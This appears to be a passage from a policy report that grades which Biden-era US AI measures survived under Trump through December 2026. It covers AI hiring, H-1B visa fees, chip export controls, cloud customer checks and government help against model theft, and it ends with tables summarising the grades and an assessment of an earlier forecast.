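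Not all of these people worked on AI, and there is no official count of how many of Biden's 250 recruits left. Across the whole federal workforce, about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and 68,000 joined, a net loss of roughly 249,000, according to the personnel office's director, Scott Kupor. AI projects depend on many of these jobs too, including model testing at CAISI and human oversight of AI at the Agriculture Department.

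In July 2025, while the workforce was still shrinking, Trump's Action Plan recommended that agencies recruit leading AI researchers, particularly for CAISI, the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. It also proposed a scheme for lending AI specialists between agencies. The reasoning, close to Biden's, was that the government cannot evaluate the most advanced models without people who understand them.

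In December 2025, the personnel office announced the U.S. Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 engineers and other technologists for two-year terms, with help from companies such as Apple, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. That target is about four times the 250 people Biden's drive reportedly hired in its first year. Because the terms are short, agencies will soon have to replace the people they train.

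Trump added a reserve of outside AI experts in NSPM-11 in June 2026. The reserve could give the security agencies access to people who would not take a permanent government job, but it cannot replace the staff who run an office every day.

Hiring AI specialists therefore counts as recast on paper at both dates, because the Action Plan and later programmes gave officials much the same task as EO 14110 had. In practice, the government lost technical staff for most of 2025. With the Tech Force, the administration may have changed course after seeing what its agencies lacked, or it may have wanted technologists all along but preferred to choose its own. Either way, it agreed with Biden that the government needs more technologists.

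### Skilled immigration

Biden sought more AI talent through immigration as well as hiring. In EO 14110, he told officials to speed up visas for AI specialists and make it easier for them to stay. In NSM-25, he went further and called the ability of highly skilled noncitizens to work in the country "a national security priority". He argued that the American AI industry rested "in substantial part" on immigrant scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs.

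Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security Departments to use "all available legal authorities" to help attract such people and bring them in quickly, with appropriate vetting. He gave his national security adviser 90 days to convene agencies to look for ways to streamline visas for people who work with sensitive technologies. The deadline was 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration.

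In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers recommended more training for Americans but made no recommendation on skilled immigration. On 19 September 2025, Trump issued a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with certain new H-1B visa petitions. Employers use these visas to hire foreign workers with specialized knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) reports that technology companies use them most. Each visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more. Congress limits the main programme to 65,000 visas a year.

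NSM-25 was still in force when Trump introduced the fee. For more than eight months, official policy was both to help AI specialists immigrate and to charge employers $100,000 for many of the visas those specialists would need.

Trump argued that companies used H-1B visas to replace American workers with cheaper foreign ones. A high fee could discourage that while still admitting the most valuable people. Spread over three years, $100,000 is about $33,000 a year, which a leading AI company could easily pay for a top researcher. A university or a young company would find it much harder, and NSM-25 was meant to attract entrepreneurs and scientists as well as employees of large firms. At best, the fee selects among skilled immigrants rather than attracting more of them.

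Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 H-1B visa fee is legal. The dispute is largely over whether the fee is a restriction on entry, which Congress has given the president broad power to impose, or a tax, which only Congress can impose. On 24 December 2025, a federal court in Washington, D.C. treated it as a restriction on entry and upheld it. An appeals court has agreed to hear the challengers' appeal quickly (National Law Review's *$100K H-1B Fee Case Fast-Tracked in Federal Appeals Court* (2026)).

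Twenty states won a separate case in Massachusetts against the $100,000 H-1B visa fee. On 8 June 2026, the judge ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority and intruded on Congress's power over taxes and immigration, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *Federal judge blocks $100,000 fee for H-1B visa applications* (2026). Four days later the judge paused the ruling, so the government could charge the fee again while it sought relief from the appeals court. The appeals court refused the government's request on 24 July, which meant the fee could not be enforced while the appeal continued, according to *Appeals Court Keeps H-1B Fee Blocked During Ongoing Appeals Process* from CUPA-HR, an association of university personnel staff.

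The appeals court thought the government was unlikely to win but had not yet decided the case. The proclamation was due to expire on 20 September 2026 unless Trump extended it, according to Klasko Immigration Law Partners (2026).

These rulings do not mean that Biden's policy survived. A lawsuit or an expiry date may free employers from paying the fee, but neither restores the instruction to agencies to seek out AI specialists abroad, which ended with NSM-25 in June 2026. The policy of recruiting AI talent into government therefore survived, but the policy of attracting it to the country did not. Both addressed the same need for expertise, but more immigration conflicted with one of Trump's main political commitments and hiring technologists did not.

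### The grades

| Measure | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource | Kept | Kept |
| Federal sites for data centres | Recast | Recast |
| Faster permits | Recast | Recast |
| Developers pay for their own power and grid connections | Dropped | Returned, as a pledge |
| Clean-power and labour conditions | Dropped | Dropped |
| AISI testing agreements for models on federal sites | Dropped | Dropped |
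| Hiring AI specialists | Recast on paper, with heavy staff losses in practice | Recast, with new programmes |
| Skilled immigration as a priority | Kept on paper in NSM-25 | Dropped |

The grade for the rule on developers' costs is the least certain. Energy Department officials may have asked bidders to cover these costs before the pledge existed. If so, the rule was recast without lapsing.

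## Chip exports, cloud customers and theft of models

Both administrations planned to stay ahead of China by building up AI at home and by stopping China from using American chips, cloud services and models to catch up. Not all of the measures aimed at China survived the change of administration, despite a common claim that such measures always do because the two parties largely agree about China. Shaw (2025) predicted in *The National Security Memo on AI* that Trump would probably keep or expand the parts of NSM-25 meant to slow China's progress, but might also ease export restrictions in return for concessions on other subjects. Trump did both, and two ambitious Biden-era measures never took effect.

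### The rule on cloud customers

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip because of export controls may still be able to rent one over the internet. The Commerce Department decided in January 2009 that selling computing power this way was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

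In EO 14110, Biden told Commerce to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The main threshold was initially 10²⁶ operations, the same as for developers' own reporting duty.

BIS proposed the rule on 29 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it carried out parts of two presidential orders, EO 14110 and EO 13984. Trump signed EO 13984 on his last full day in office in January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American servers. The rule would have required cloud companies and their foreign resellers to collect identifying information about their customers. Commerce noted in its announcement that other industries already make similar checks.

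If a company in Shanghai had rented 25,000 chips from an American provider for four months to train a model, the provider would have checked the company's identity and reported the training run to Commerce. The report alone would not have stopped the run, but Trump's 2021 order let Commerce restrict providers' dealings with particular customers or countries.

Biden's officials had a year to finish the cloud customer rule and did not. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and there is no known final rule or formal withdrawal. The revocation of EO 14110 removed the basis for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks also rested on Trump's own order. His officials could have completed that part of the rule without endorsing anything of Biden's, so hostility to Biden's agenda does not fully explain why they didn't.

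### The diffusion rule

Biden's Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule under export law, not under EO 14110. It relied mainly on the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump had signed in 2018. The comparison includes the rule because it was the most far-reaching Biden-era measure on AI exports.

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. Until then, exporters had needed licences for advanced chips mainly when they sold to China and other risky destinations. In BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the agency extended the requirement to the whole world and then made exceptions, which sorted countries into three groups:

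| Destination | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Almost unlimited |
| Most other countries | Limited, with exceptions for small orders and larger amounts for approved data centres |
| China, Russia, other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Almost none |

BIS measured the limits in "total processing performance" (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A typical country in the middle group could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million by the end of 2027, the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s.

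The rule also required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published the weights.

The case for worldwide licensing was that a rule aimed only at China is easy to get around through a third country. Licensing would also have let officials see where companies were building large clusters, and the promise of more chips would have given other governments a reason to accept security conditions. Critics mainly objected that the middle group included friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland, Israel and India, which might buy Chinese chips if they could not get enough American ones. Even the chip industry's lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), accepted the principle of control, calling export controls "an important tool for safeguarding national security" in its comments on the rule.

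### The rescission and the gap it left

Exporters were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Two days earlier, Commerce announced that it would rescind and replace the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) links the decision to protests from industry and American allies. Commerce argued that the rule would hold back innovation and harm relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Trump was in the Gulf that week, announcing AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, both in the middle group.

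No general replacement followed for 18 months. Commerce had announced the change in a press release but left the regulation on the books. BIS could have repealed it quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual public-comment procedure. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release legally counted as a rule, the law firm Pillsbury reports.

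The delay also cast doubt on an older control aimed at China, apparently as a side effect. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring (2026) explain that when Commerce stopped enforcing the diffusion rule's worldwide requirement, it became unclear whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed that it did in guidance issued on 31 May 2026. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* adds that nobody knows how many chips exporters shipped during the year the gap lasted.

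BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of a rule that applies American controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology.

Another late Biden rule fared much better. On 16 January 2025, one day after the diffusion rule, BIS told chip factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips were AI chips that needed a licence. They could overcome the presumption in three ways, one of which applied if a designer on BIS's approved list had ordered the chips. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from ordering AI chips through front companies. A notice from BIS (2026) shows that the rule was still in operation in April 2026, and in November the agency made the presumption harder to overcome.

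### Sales to China

Trump at first restricted chip sales to China more tightly than Biden had. In April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits. But in July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with a 25% share for the government.

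The regulations followed on 15 January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then, officials presumed that they would refuse a licence for an H200. Now they decide case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speeds below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100, while Nvidia's later Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful. Exporters must meet several conditions:

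- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

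The cap may be generous in practice. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could ask to send 500,000 to China, ten times what a typical middle-group country could have imported under the diffusion rule. Oddly, a Chinese company can now get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai, but officials still presume they will refuse the same company's request for its data centre in Singapore.

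BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. But permission to export does not guarantee sales, since Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025.

Trump also used enforcement as leverage in bargaining, as Shaw had warned he might. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. Six weeks later, after a trade truce with China, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026.

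### The rule of November 2026

The administration finally dealt with rented chips in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the centre will supply more than 12 million TPP of computing to a company with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H200s. At the 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip used earlier for a training run, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Trump's officials therefore step in at a far smaller scale than Biden's officials would have under his cloud rule, and they can refuse a licence rather than just receive a report.

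Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the agency's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged.

BIS wrote this policy for data centres overseas, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it. Biden's proposed cloud rule was mainly about American cloud companies, wherever their machines were, so the BIS policy is not simply a stronger version of it.

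In the same rule, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert the chips. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. All five countries were in the diffusion rule's middle group, so the administration has brought back licence requirements for some friendly countries, though for far fewer than under the diffusion rule.

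In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) links the timing of the move to scrutiny of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have reached China.

The main rules in December 2026 were:

| Sale of advanced AI chips | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200-class or weaker, from the United States to China or Macau | Licence, decided case by case under the conditions above |
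| More powerful chips to China | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| To Chinese companies' own sites in other countries | Licence, with a presumption of refusal |
| To overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Licence, decided case by case |
| To the five countries with a high risk of diversion | Licence, except for buyers with American headquarters |

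### What happened to the Action Plan's proposals

In July 2025, Trump's advisers had proposed three ways to make chip controls work better.

The first was to use location checks to find chips that had ended up in the wrong country. In one method, a trusted server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, because even at the speed of light a signal could not make a longer round trip in that time. A slow reply proves less, since network traffic can also cause delays. The method can confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is, but it cannot find a disconnected chip.

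| Proposal | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Location checks on advanced chips | Not among the changes BIS listed in its two main chip rules of 2026 |
| Tighter enforcement, especially where the risk of diversion is high | Partly carried out: the May guidance, checks on data centres' customers and licences for five countries |
| Controls on components of chipmaking machines, to go with those on the complete machines | Not among the changes BIS listed in the same two rules |

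So officials did the most on enforcement, much of it in the final weeks of the period. They could say they had acted on the plan, but for most of 2026 the biggest change in chip policy was the decision to sell China more powerful chips.

### The arguments for restricting and for selling

The case for restriction starts from the fact that training and running the best models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and China cannot yet make enough good ones. BIS argued in the November rule that Chinese companies could use American computing power to develop models for weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed that rule and said the most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

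Supporters of wider sales reply that export revenue pays for the next generation of American chips. They also argue that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software give less business to Chinese rivals such as Huawei, and that countries that cannot buy American technology will buy it from China. The Action Plan recommended exporting complete packages of American AI technology to allies for this last reason.

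The dispute over selling chips to China depends mainly on how soon Chinese factories could replace the chips the United States withholds. Refusing sales would give up revenue for only a short delay if they could do so within a year or two, but if they needed much longer, each sale would supply something China could not otherwise get. The weaker part of the case for selling is the hope of keeping Chinese developers dependent on American chips, because China's government openly wants self-sufficiency and its companies can buy H200s now and switch later. The case for selling to friendly countries is stronger, since the United States can attach conditions and has less to fear from the buyers.

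Officials in both administrations agreed that Chinese access to American computing was a security problem, but they could not settle on a remedy, even within one administration. BIS cited national security both when it opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026 and when it restricted rented chips in November.

### Protecting models from theft

A foreign government that steals a model's weights gets the benefit of the chips without buying or renting them. In section 3.2 of NSM-25, Biden treated this mainly as a problem for the intelligence agencies. Officials had 90 days to recommend changes to those agencies' priorities so that the agencies would spot more threats to American AI. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them.

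Biden also told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider whether a deal would expose training methods or "critical technical artifacts". Those artifacts are items, such as model weights, that would make powerful AI much cheaper to recreate or use.

The Action Plan kept the aim and put more emphasis on companies. It recommended that security agencies and CAISI work with leading developers to protect their systems from hackers and disloyal employees. Trump made this an instruction in section 4(c) of the White House text of NSPM-11. The Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA had until 3 October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage practice attacks, make data centres more secure and support research that companies could not do alone.

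Trump also named a threat that Biden had not mentioned in section 3.2, "malicious distillation attacks". In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model to give similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a rival uses it to copy a model without permission, perhaps through thousands of accounts under false names. The rival never obtains the weights but can reproduce some of the abilities that were expensive to develop.

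The attacker uses the same service as paying customers, so guards at a data centre or export licences for weights would not prevent this kind of theft. The company has to recognise suspicious patterns in its traffic. The government could help by sharing what it knows about who is behind the accounts, or by warning one company about methods that another has detected. Filtering traffic more strictly may also block honest customers who ask a lot of questions.

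No public account shows which partnerships exist or whether they have stopped any theft. This kind of work would normally be secret, so the lack of a public account is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Trump's NSPM-11 does not repeat Biden's supply-chain exercise or his instruction on investment reviews, but the investment committee gets its powers from Congress and can still consider the same risks. The licence requirement for closed model weights ended with the diffusion rule, so Commerce used an individual letter to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

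### The grades

| Measure | July 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and reports on foreign cloud customers | Dropped in practice; never final | Dropped in practice |
| Worldwide chip licensing under the diffusion rule | Dropped | Dropped, with narrower licensing for five countries |
| Export licences for closed model weights | Dropped | Dropped |
| Licences for chip sales to China | Kept | Recast, with looser terms for H200-class chips |
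| Licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad | Kept on paper, in doubt in practice | Kept |
| Checks by chip factories on their customers | Kept | Recast, with stricter terms |
| Intelligence priorities and the supply-chain list | Kept on paper | Dropped, unless a classified text continues them |
| Government help for companies against theft | Kept | Recast |

The grade for worldwide licensing is the most debatable. The five-country requirement serves part of the diffusion rule's purpose, so "returned" would also be defensible for those countries. But BIS no longer tries to ration chips across most of the world, which was the rule's main purpose.

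## What the surviving measures have in common

The seven groups contain 40 measures, counting closely related ones in the same row as one. The grades in the table apply to official texts, and the last column describes practice in December 2026. "Unknown" means there is no good public evidence either way.

| Measure | July 2025 | December 2026 | In practice, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office for testing AI models | Recast | Recast | Working, with few staff |
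| Voluntary tests for weapons and hacking risks | Kept | Recast | Working; few results public |
| The NSA's classified hacking tests | Kept | Recast | Unknown |
| Tests for discrimination and other social harms | Dropped | Dropped | None known |
| Research on how models work and fail | Kept | Recast | Unknown |
| Developers' duty to report | Dropped | Dropped | None |
| Security agencies' tests of their own AI | Kept | Recast | Unknown |
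| Human responsibility for military AI | Kept | Recast | Unknown |
| Faster military adoption, from several suppliers | Kept | Recast | Working |
| Bans on unlawful surveillance and suppressing speech | Kept | Recast | Unknown |
| Other banned uses, including the nuclear rule | Kept | Dropped | No published replacement |
| Security agencies' high-impact safeguards | Kept | Dropped | No published replacement |
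| Civil-rights and human-rights rules for security agencies | Kept | Dropped | No published replacement |
| Promotion of international norms | Kept | Dropped | None known |
| Directive on autonomous weapons | Kept | Kept | Unknown |
| Public inventories and compliance plans | Kept | Kept | Working, with gaps |
| Civilian AI officers and boards | Recast | Recast | Working, with gaps |
| Civilian impact assessments, tests and monitoring | Recast | Recast | Partly; many records incomplete |
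| Purchasing rules on competition and data | Recast | Recast | Unknown |
| Group comparisons, notices, opt-outs and suppliers' bias reports | Dropped | Dropped | Optional |
| Anti-discrimination guidance for employers and lenders | Dropped | Dropped | None |
| Anti-discrimination guidance on housing | Kept | Dropped | None |
| Research on AI and jobs, and retraining | Recast | Recast | Unknown |
| DNA screening | Kept | Recast | Not fully in force until October 2027 |
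| National AI Research Resource | Kept | Kept | Working and growing |
| Federal sites for data centres | Recast | Recast | Developers chosen; nothing running |
| Faster permits | Recast | Recast | Unknown |
| Developers pay for power and grid connections | Dropped | Returned | Under way, as a pledge |
| Clean-power and labour conditions | Dropped | Dropped | None |
| Testing agreements for models on federal sites | Dropped | Dropped | None |
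| Hiring AI specialists | Recast | Recast | Under way after heavy losses |
| Skilled immigration as a priority | Kept | Dropped | None |
| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Dropped | Dropped | Never took effect |
| Worldwide chip licensing | Dropped | Dropped | Never took effect |
| Export licences for model weights | Dropped | Dropped | Never took effect |
| Licences for chip sales to China | Kept | Recast | Working, on looser terms |
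| Licences for Chinese companies' sites abroad | Kept | Kept | Working, after a year of doubt |
| Chip factories' checks on customers | Kept | Recast | Working |
| Intelligence priorities and supply-chain list | Kept | Dropped | Unknown |
| Government help against model theft | Kept | Recast | Unknown |

In July 2025, 22 of the 40 measures counted as kept, eight as recast and ten as dropped. By December 2026, only four still had their Biden-era form. Of the rest, officials had recast 19, dropped 16 and brought one back.

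All eight measures that officials had recast by July 2025 remained in December 2026, while seven of the 22 they had left alone were gone. Fourteen of the 19 grade changes resulted wholly or partly from NSPM-11, so the grades reflect far fewer than 40 separate decisions. The counts describe this set of measures and are not a reliable guide to whether others would survive.

For ten of the 24 survivors, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone is doing the work. Six of the ten belong to the military and intelligence agencies, which keep most of their work on them secret. Even for the testing office, the evidence is mixed. IFP, a think tank, puts the office's operating budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million in press reports, but still considers it too small for the office's tasks. However, NIST lists new guidance from the office, including a draft, open for public comment until 22 February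 2027, on measuring how much a model adds to what its user could do without it.

### Five features compared

"Survived" here means kept, recast or returned.

| Feature | Survived, July 2025 | Survived, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No legal duty on companies | 27 of 33 | 21 of 33 |
| Legal duty on companies | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Mainly about security | 16 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Mainly about rights | 6 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
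| Mainly about growth or administration | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Required by Congress | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Not required by Congress | 29 of 39 | 23 of 39 |
| Little cost to companies | 26 of 31 | 19 of 31 |
| Higher cost to companies | 4 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Clearly running in January 2025 | 11 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Not clearly running | 19 of 27 | 14 of 27 |

**Voluntary or mandatory.** Seven of the 40 measures imposed legal duties on companies, or would have: the reporting duty, the cloud checks and the five export rules on chips and model weights. The other 33 bound only government agencies, or applied to people who volunteered or wanted federal money, land or contracts. Three of the seven mandatory measures survived, and all three target Chinese buyers. Licences for chip sales to China are the worst fit for a pattern of survivors that put little burden on companies, because they are compulsory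 and reduce American companies' sales, but both presidents kept them.

**Security or rights.** The nine rights measures are the social-harm tests, the four sets of limits on security agencies, the civilian safeguards, the group comparisons and the two sets of anti-discrimination guidance. Some of these also protect safety, so the division between rights and security measures is rough. By December 2026, only the civilian safeguards and the bans on unlawful surveillance and suppressing speech had survived. A security purpose predicted survival much less reliably than a rights purpose predicted removal, since eight of the 21 security measures had also gone. The clearest exception is worldwide chip licensing, which Biden's officials justified on security grounds and Trump's officials abandoned within four months.

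**Statute or presidential order.** Congress required only one of the surviving measures, the inventories and compliance plans. One measure is too few to show how well a statute protects a policy, but 23 others survived without a requirement from Congress. Congress had also granted the powers behind the seven mandatory measures, but it let officials decide whether to use them, and they dropped four. The testing office fits least well with the idea that policies survive because a statute protects them, since it survived the change of administration with no law to protect it.

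**Cost to industry.** The nine costlier measures are DNA screening, the cloud checks, the two sets of conditions on data-centre developers and the five export rules. They could cost companies sales, equipment or time spent checking customers. By July 2025, cheap measures had survived about twice as often as costly ones (84% against 44%). By December 2026 the gap had almost closed (61% against 56%), mainly because Trump had ended many limits on the government's own use of AI, which cost companies little. The reporting duty fits the earlier pattern worst, since it would also have cost companies little but ended on Trump's first day.

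**Already running.** There is clear evidence of work under way in January 2025 for at least 13 measures:

- the testing office and its voluntary tests
- the survey of developers under the reporting duty
- the weapons directive
- the civilian inventories, AI officers and safeguards
- both sets of anti-discrimination guidance
- the National AI Research Resource
- AI hiring
- the two older licence requirements for chips

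These measures did better than the rest at both dates. The rule on checks by chip factories fits the pattern least well, because it was four days old when Trump took office and his officials later tightened it.

### How the events of 2026 changed the pattern

In July 2025, most of the 30 surviving measures were voluntary and most were about security, but only 13 were both. That combination described the measures that dealt directly with AI developers much better. Officials had kept voluntary testing and help against theft, and had dropped the reporting duty and the licences for model weights.

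By December 2026 both halves of this pattern looked weaker. Trump had ended NSM-25 and several security measures with it, including the supply-chain list and the priority for skilled immigrants. The meaning of "voluntary" had also become less clear. The White House text of EO 14409 disclaims licensing, but officials restricted two companies' models within a month.

Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of intervening in individual companies without clear rules. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an involuntary approval system from the start. In the Center for American Progress article on licensing, Conner finds only two main kinds of regulation of AI and cloud companies in EO 14110, the reporting duty and the cloud checks, and considers both minor compared with what Trump's officials have built. Both count as dropped in this report.

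Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that Trump had governed through broad personal discretion all along, so the order was not a change of course. That explains how one administration could cut written rules while putting more pressure on individual companies, but it explains less well why officials began drafting the order only after Anthropic announced Mythos.

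The five features describe official texts, so they miss most of this pressure. If the voluntary tests counted as mandatory, the survivors among mandatory measures would rise only from three of seven to four of eight, but the description of how Washington treats AI developers would change completely. Outsiders cannot determine whether the tests are mandatory in practice, because the terms of the review are still secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the national cyber director's office declined to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them. The two sides had reached an agreement in September.

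### A forecast from January 2025

Patterns are easy to find once the results are known, so a forecast made beforehand is a better test. In January 2025, Shaw published such a forecast for the Institute for Law & AI, on which parts of NSM-25 would last. Some of his predictions are much firmer than others, so the table scores only those that some outcome could have proved wrong.

| Prediction | Shaw's wording | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
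|---|---|---|---|
| Trump repeals the provisions on bias first | "in all likelihood" | They ended in June 2026, with everything else | Right, except on the order |
| Testing and risk management last | "may survive", but full repeal is possible | Trump kept testing and dropped most safeguards | Too hedged |
| Trump maintains or expands measures against foreign threats | "seems likely" | He continued some and left out others | Half right |
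| Trump continues or expands infrastructure measures, without the focus on clean power | "seems poised" | He did | Right |
| AI hiring and training last | "likely to survive in some form" | They did, after heavy staff losses | Right on paper |
| Skilled-immigration measures last | "uncertain" | Trump dropped them | Too hedged |
| Trump repeals the whole memorandum and replaces parts of it | "possible" | He did | Too hedged |
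| The memorandum's fate is an early sign of Trump's AI policy | "will serve" | He replaced it almost a year after the Action Plan | Wrong |

Of the five predictions that can be scored, three were right, one was half right and one was wrong. The score would have been lower in July 2025, because the bias provisions that Shaw expected to be removed first were still in force.

Shaw expected Trump to build on three parts of NSM-25 that deal with foreign threats, unless he repealed the whole memorandum: intelligence priorities, checks on foreign investment and the supply-chain work. The White House text of NSPM-11 clearly continues only the intelligence work. In section 4(e), Trump told the agencies to prioritize studying foreign AI technologies, uses and policies that threaten the United States. Shaw also thought Trump might target China more openly than Biden had, but NSPM-11 does not mention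 China.

The infrastructure forecast has proved accurate in more detail. Shaw expected Trump to support fossil fuels as well as clean power, and to keep the National AI Research Resource, perhaps with less money than Biden's officials wanted. He also thought Trump might remove conditions on childcare, union labour and the environment from subsidies for chip factories, and the Action Plan recommended removing policy requirements from that programme. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a plan for secure computing facilities and a system for security agencies to share data and models. Both resemble projects in NSM-25 that Shaw had expected to continue.

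Shaw's reasoning on testing was better than his hedged conclusion. He noticed that NSM-25, unlike EO 14110, placed no requirements on companies, and thought Trump might keep its testing provisions for that reason. He also pointed out that Trump had treated safety worries as an obstacle to AI adoption in a 2019 order. Someone who holds that view can support testing to speed up adoption without sharing Biden's other reasons for it.

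Many of Shaw's successful predictions relied on Trump's first-term record, and the same method would have worked for immigration. Shaw noted that Trump had repeatedly cut H-1B visas for skilled workers then, but left the question open because he gave at least as much weight to Trump's recent praise for the visas and to the advisers who supported them.

### The July 2025 debate over continuity

Trump presented the Action Plan as a sharp contrast to Biden's policies, and many early readers agreed. In *Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, Iyer (2025) called the plan a "sharp departure" from Biden's focus on safety. Iyer also included a statement from Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, who said the difference between the administrations was "effectively night and day". National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) also described a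 clear turn from regulation to deregulation.

These readers were mostly comparing aims, and Sebastian Mallaby was too. He was one of seven experts who assessed the plan in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump’s AI Action Plan* (Brandt, Duffy and colleagues). Mallaby argued that Biden had tried to balance a lead over China, rapid adoption and protection against risks, while Trump was pursuing the first two at the expense of protection.

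Readers who compared policy tools found much more continuity. Whitford (2025), in *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, saw it most in the study and testing of advanced models. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) found it in infrastructure, public computing and export controls, but not in reporting requirements or civil rights. Michael Horowitz, another of the seven experts, thought large parts of the plan fitted a continuing bipartisan approach.

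Friedler and Selbst (2025) made a similar comparison of the rules for civilian agencies in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*. They found that the two administrations agreed on five points, including the ban on using high-impact systems without safeguards, and disagreed on two, equity and notice to the people affected.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, and some observers held both views. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) describes a "notable shift" in vision but continuity in model evaluation and public computing. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, also in Iyer's collection, said the plan would increase oversight of AI systems while avoiding firm regulation.

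Other analysts doubted that government institutions could carry out the plan, whatever its aims. Stanford HAI counted 103 actions in the plan, about a third of them without a lead agency and none with a timeline. Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, noted that NIST had lost staff and morale just as the plan gave it a long list of new tasks. According to the Atlantic Council, the State Department had just closed the office that would have pursued one of the plan's goals, countering China in technical standards bodies. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration’s AI Action Plan* accepts that the plan continued several of Biden's priorities, but warns that the administration had been cutting the young technical staff it would need.

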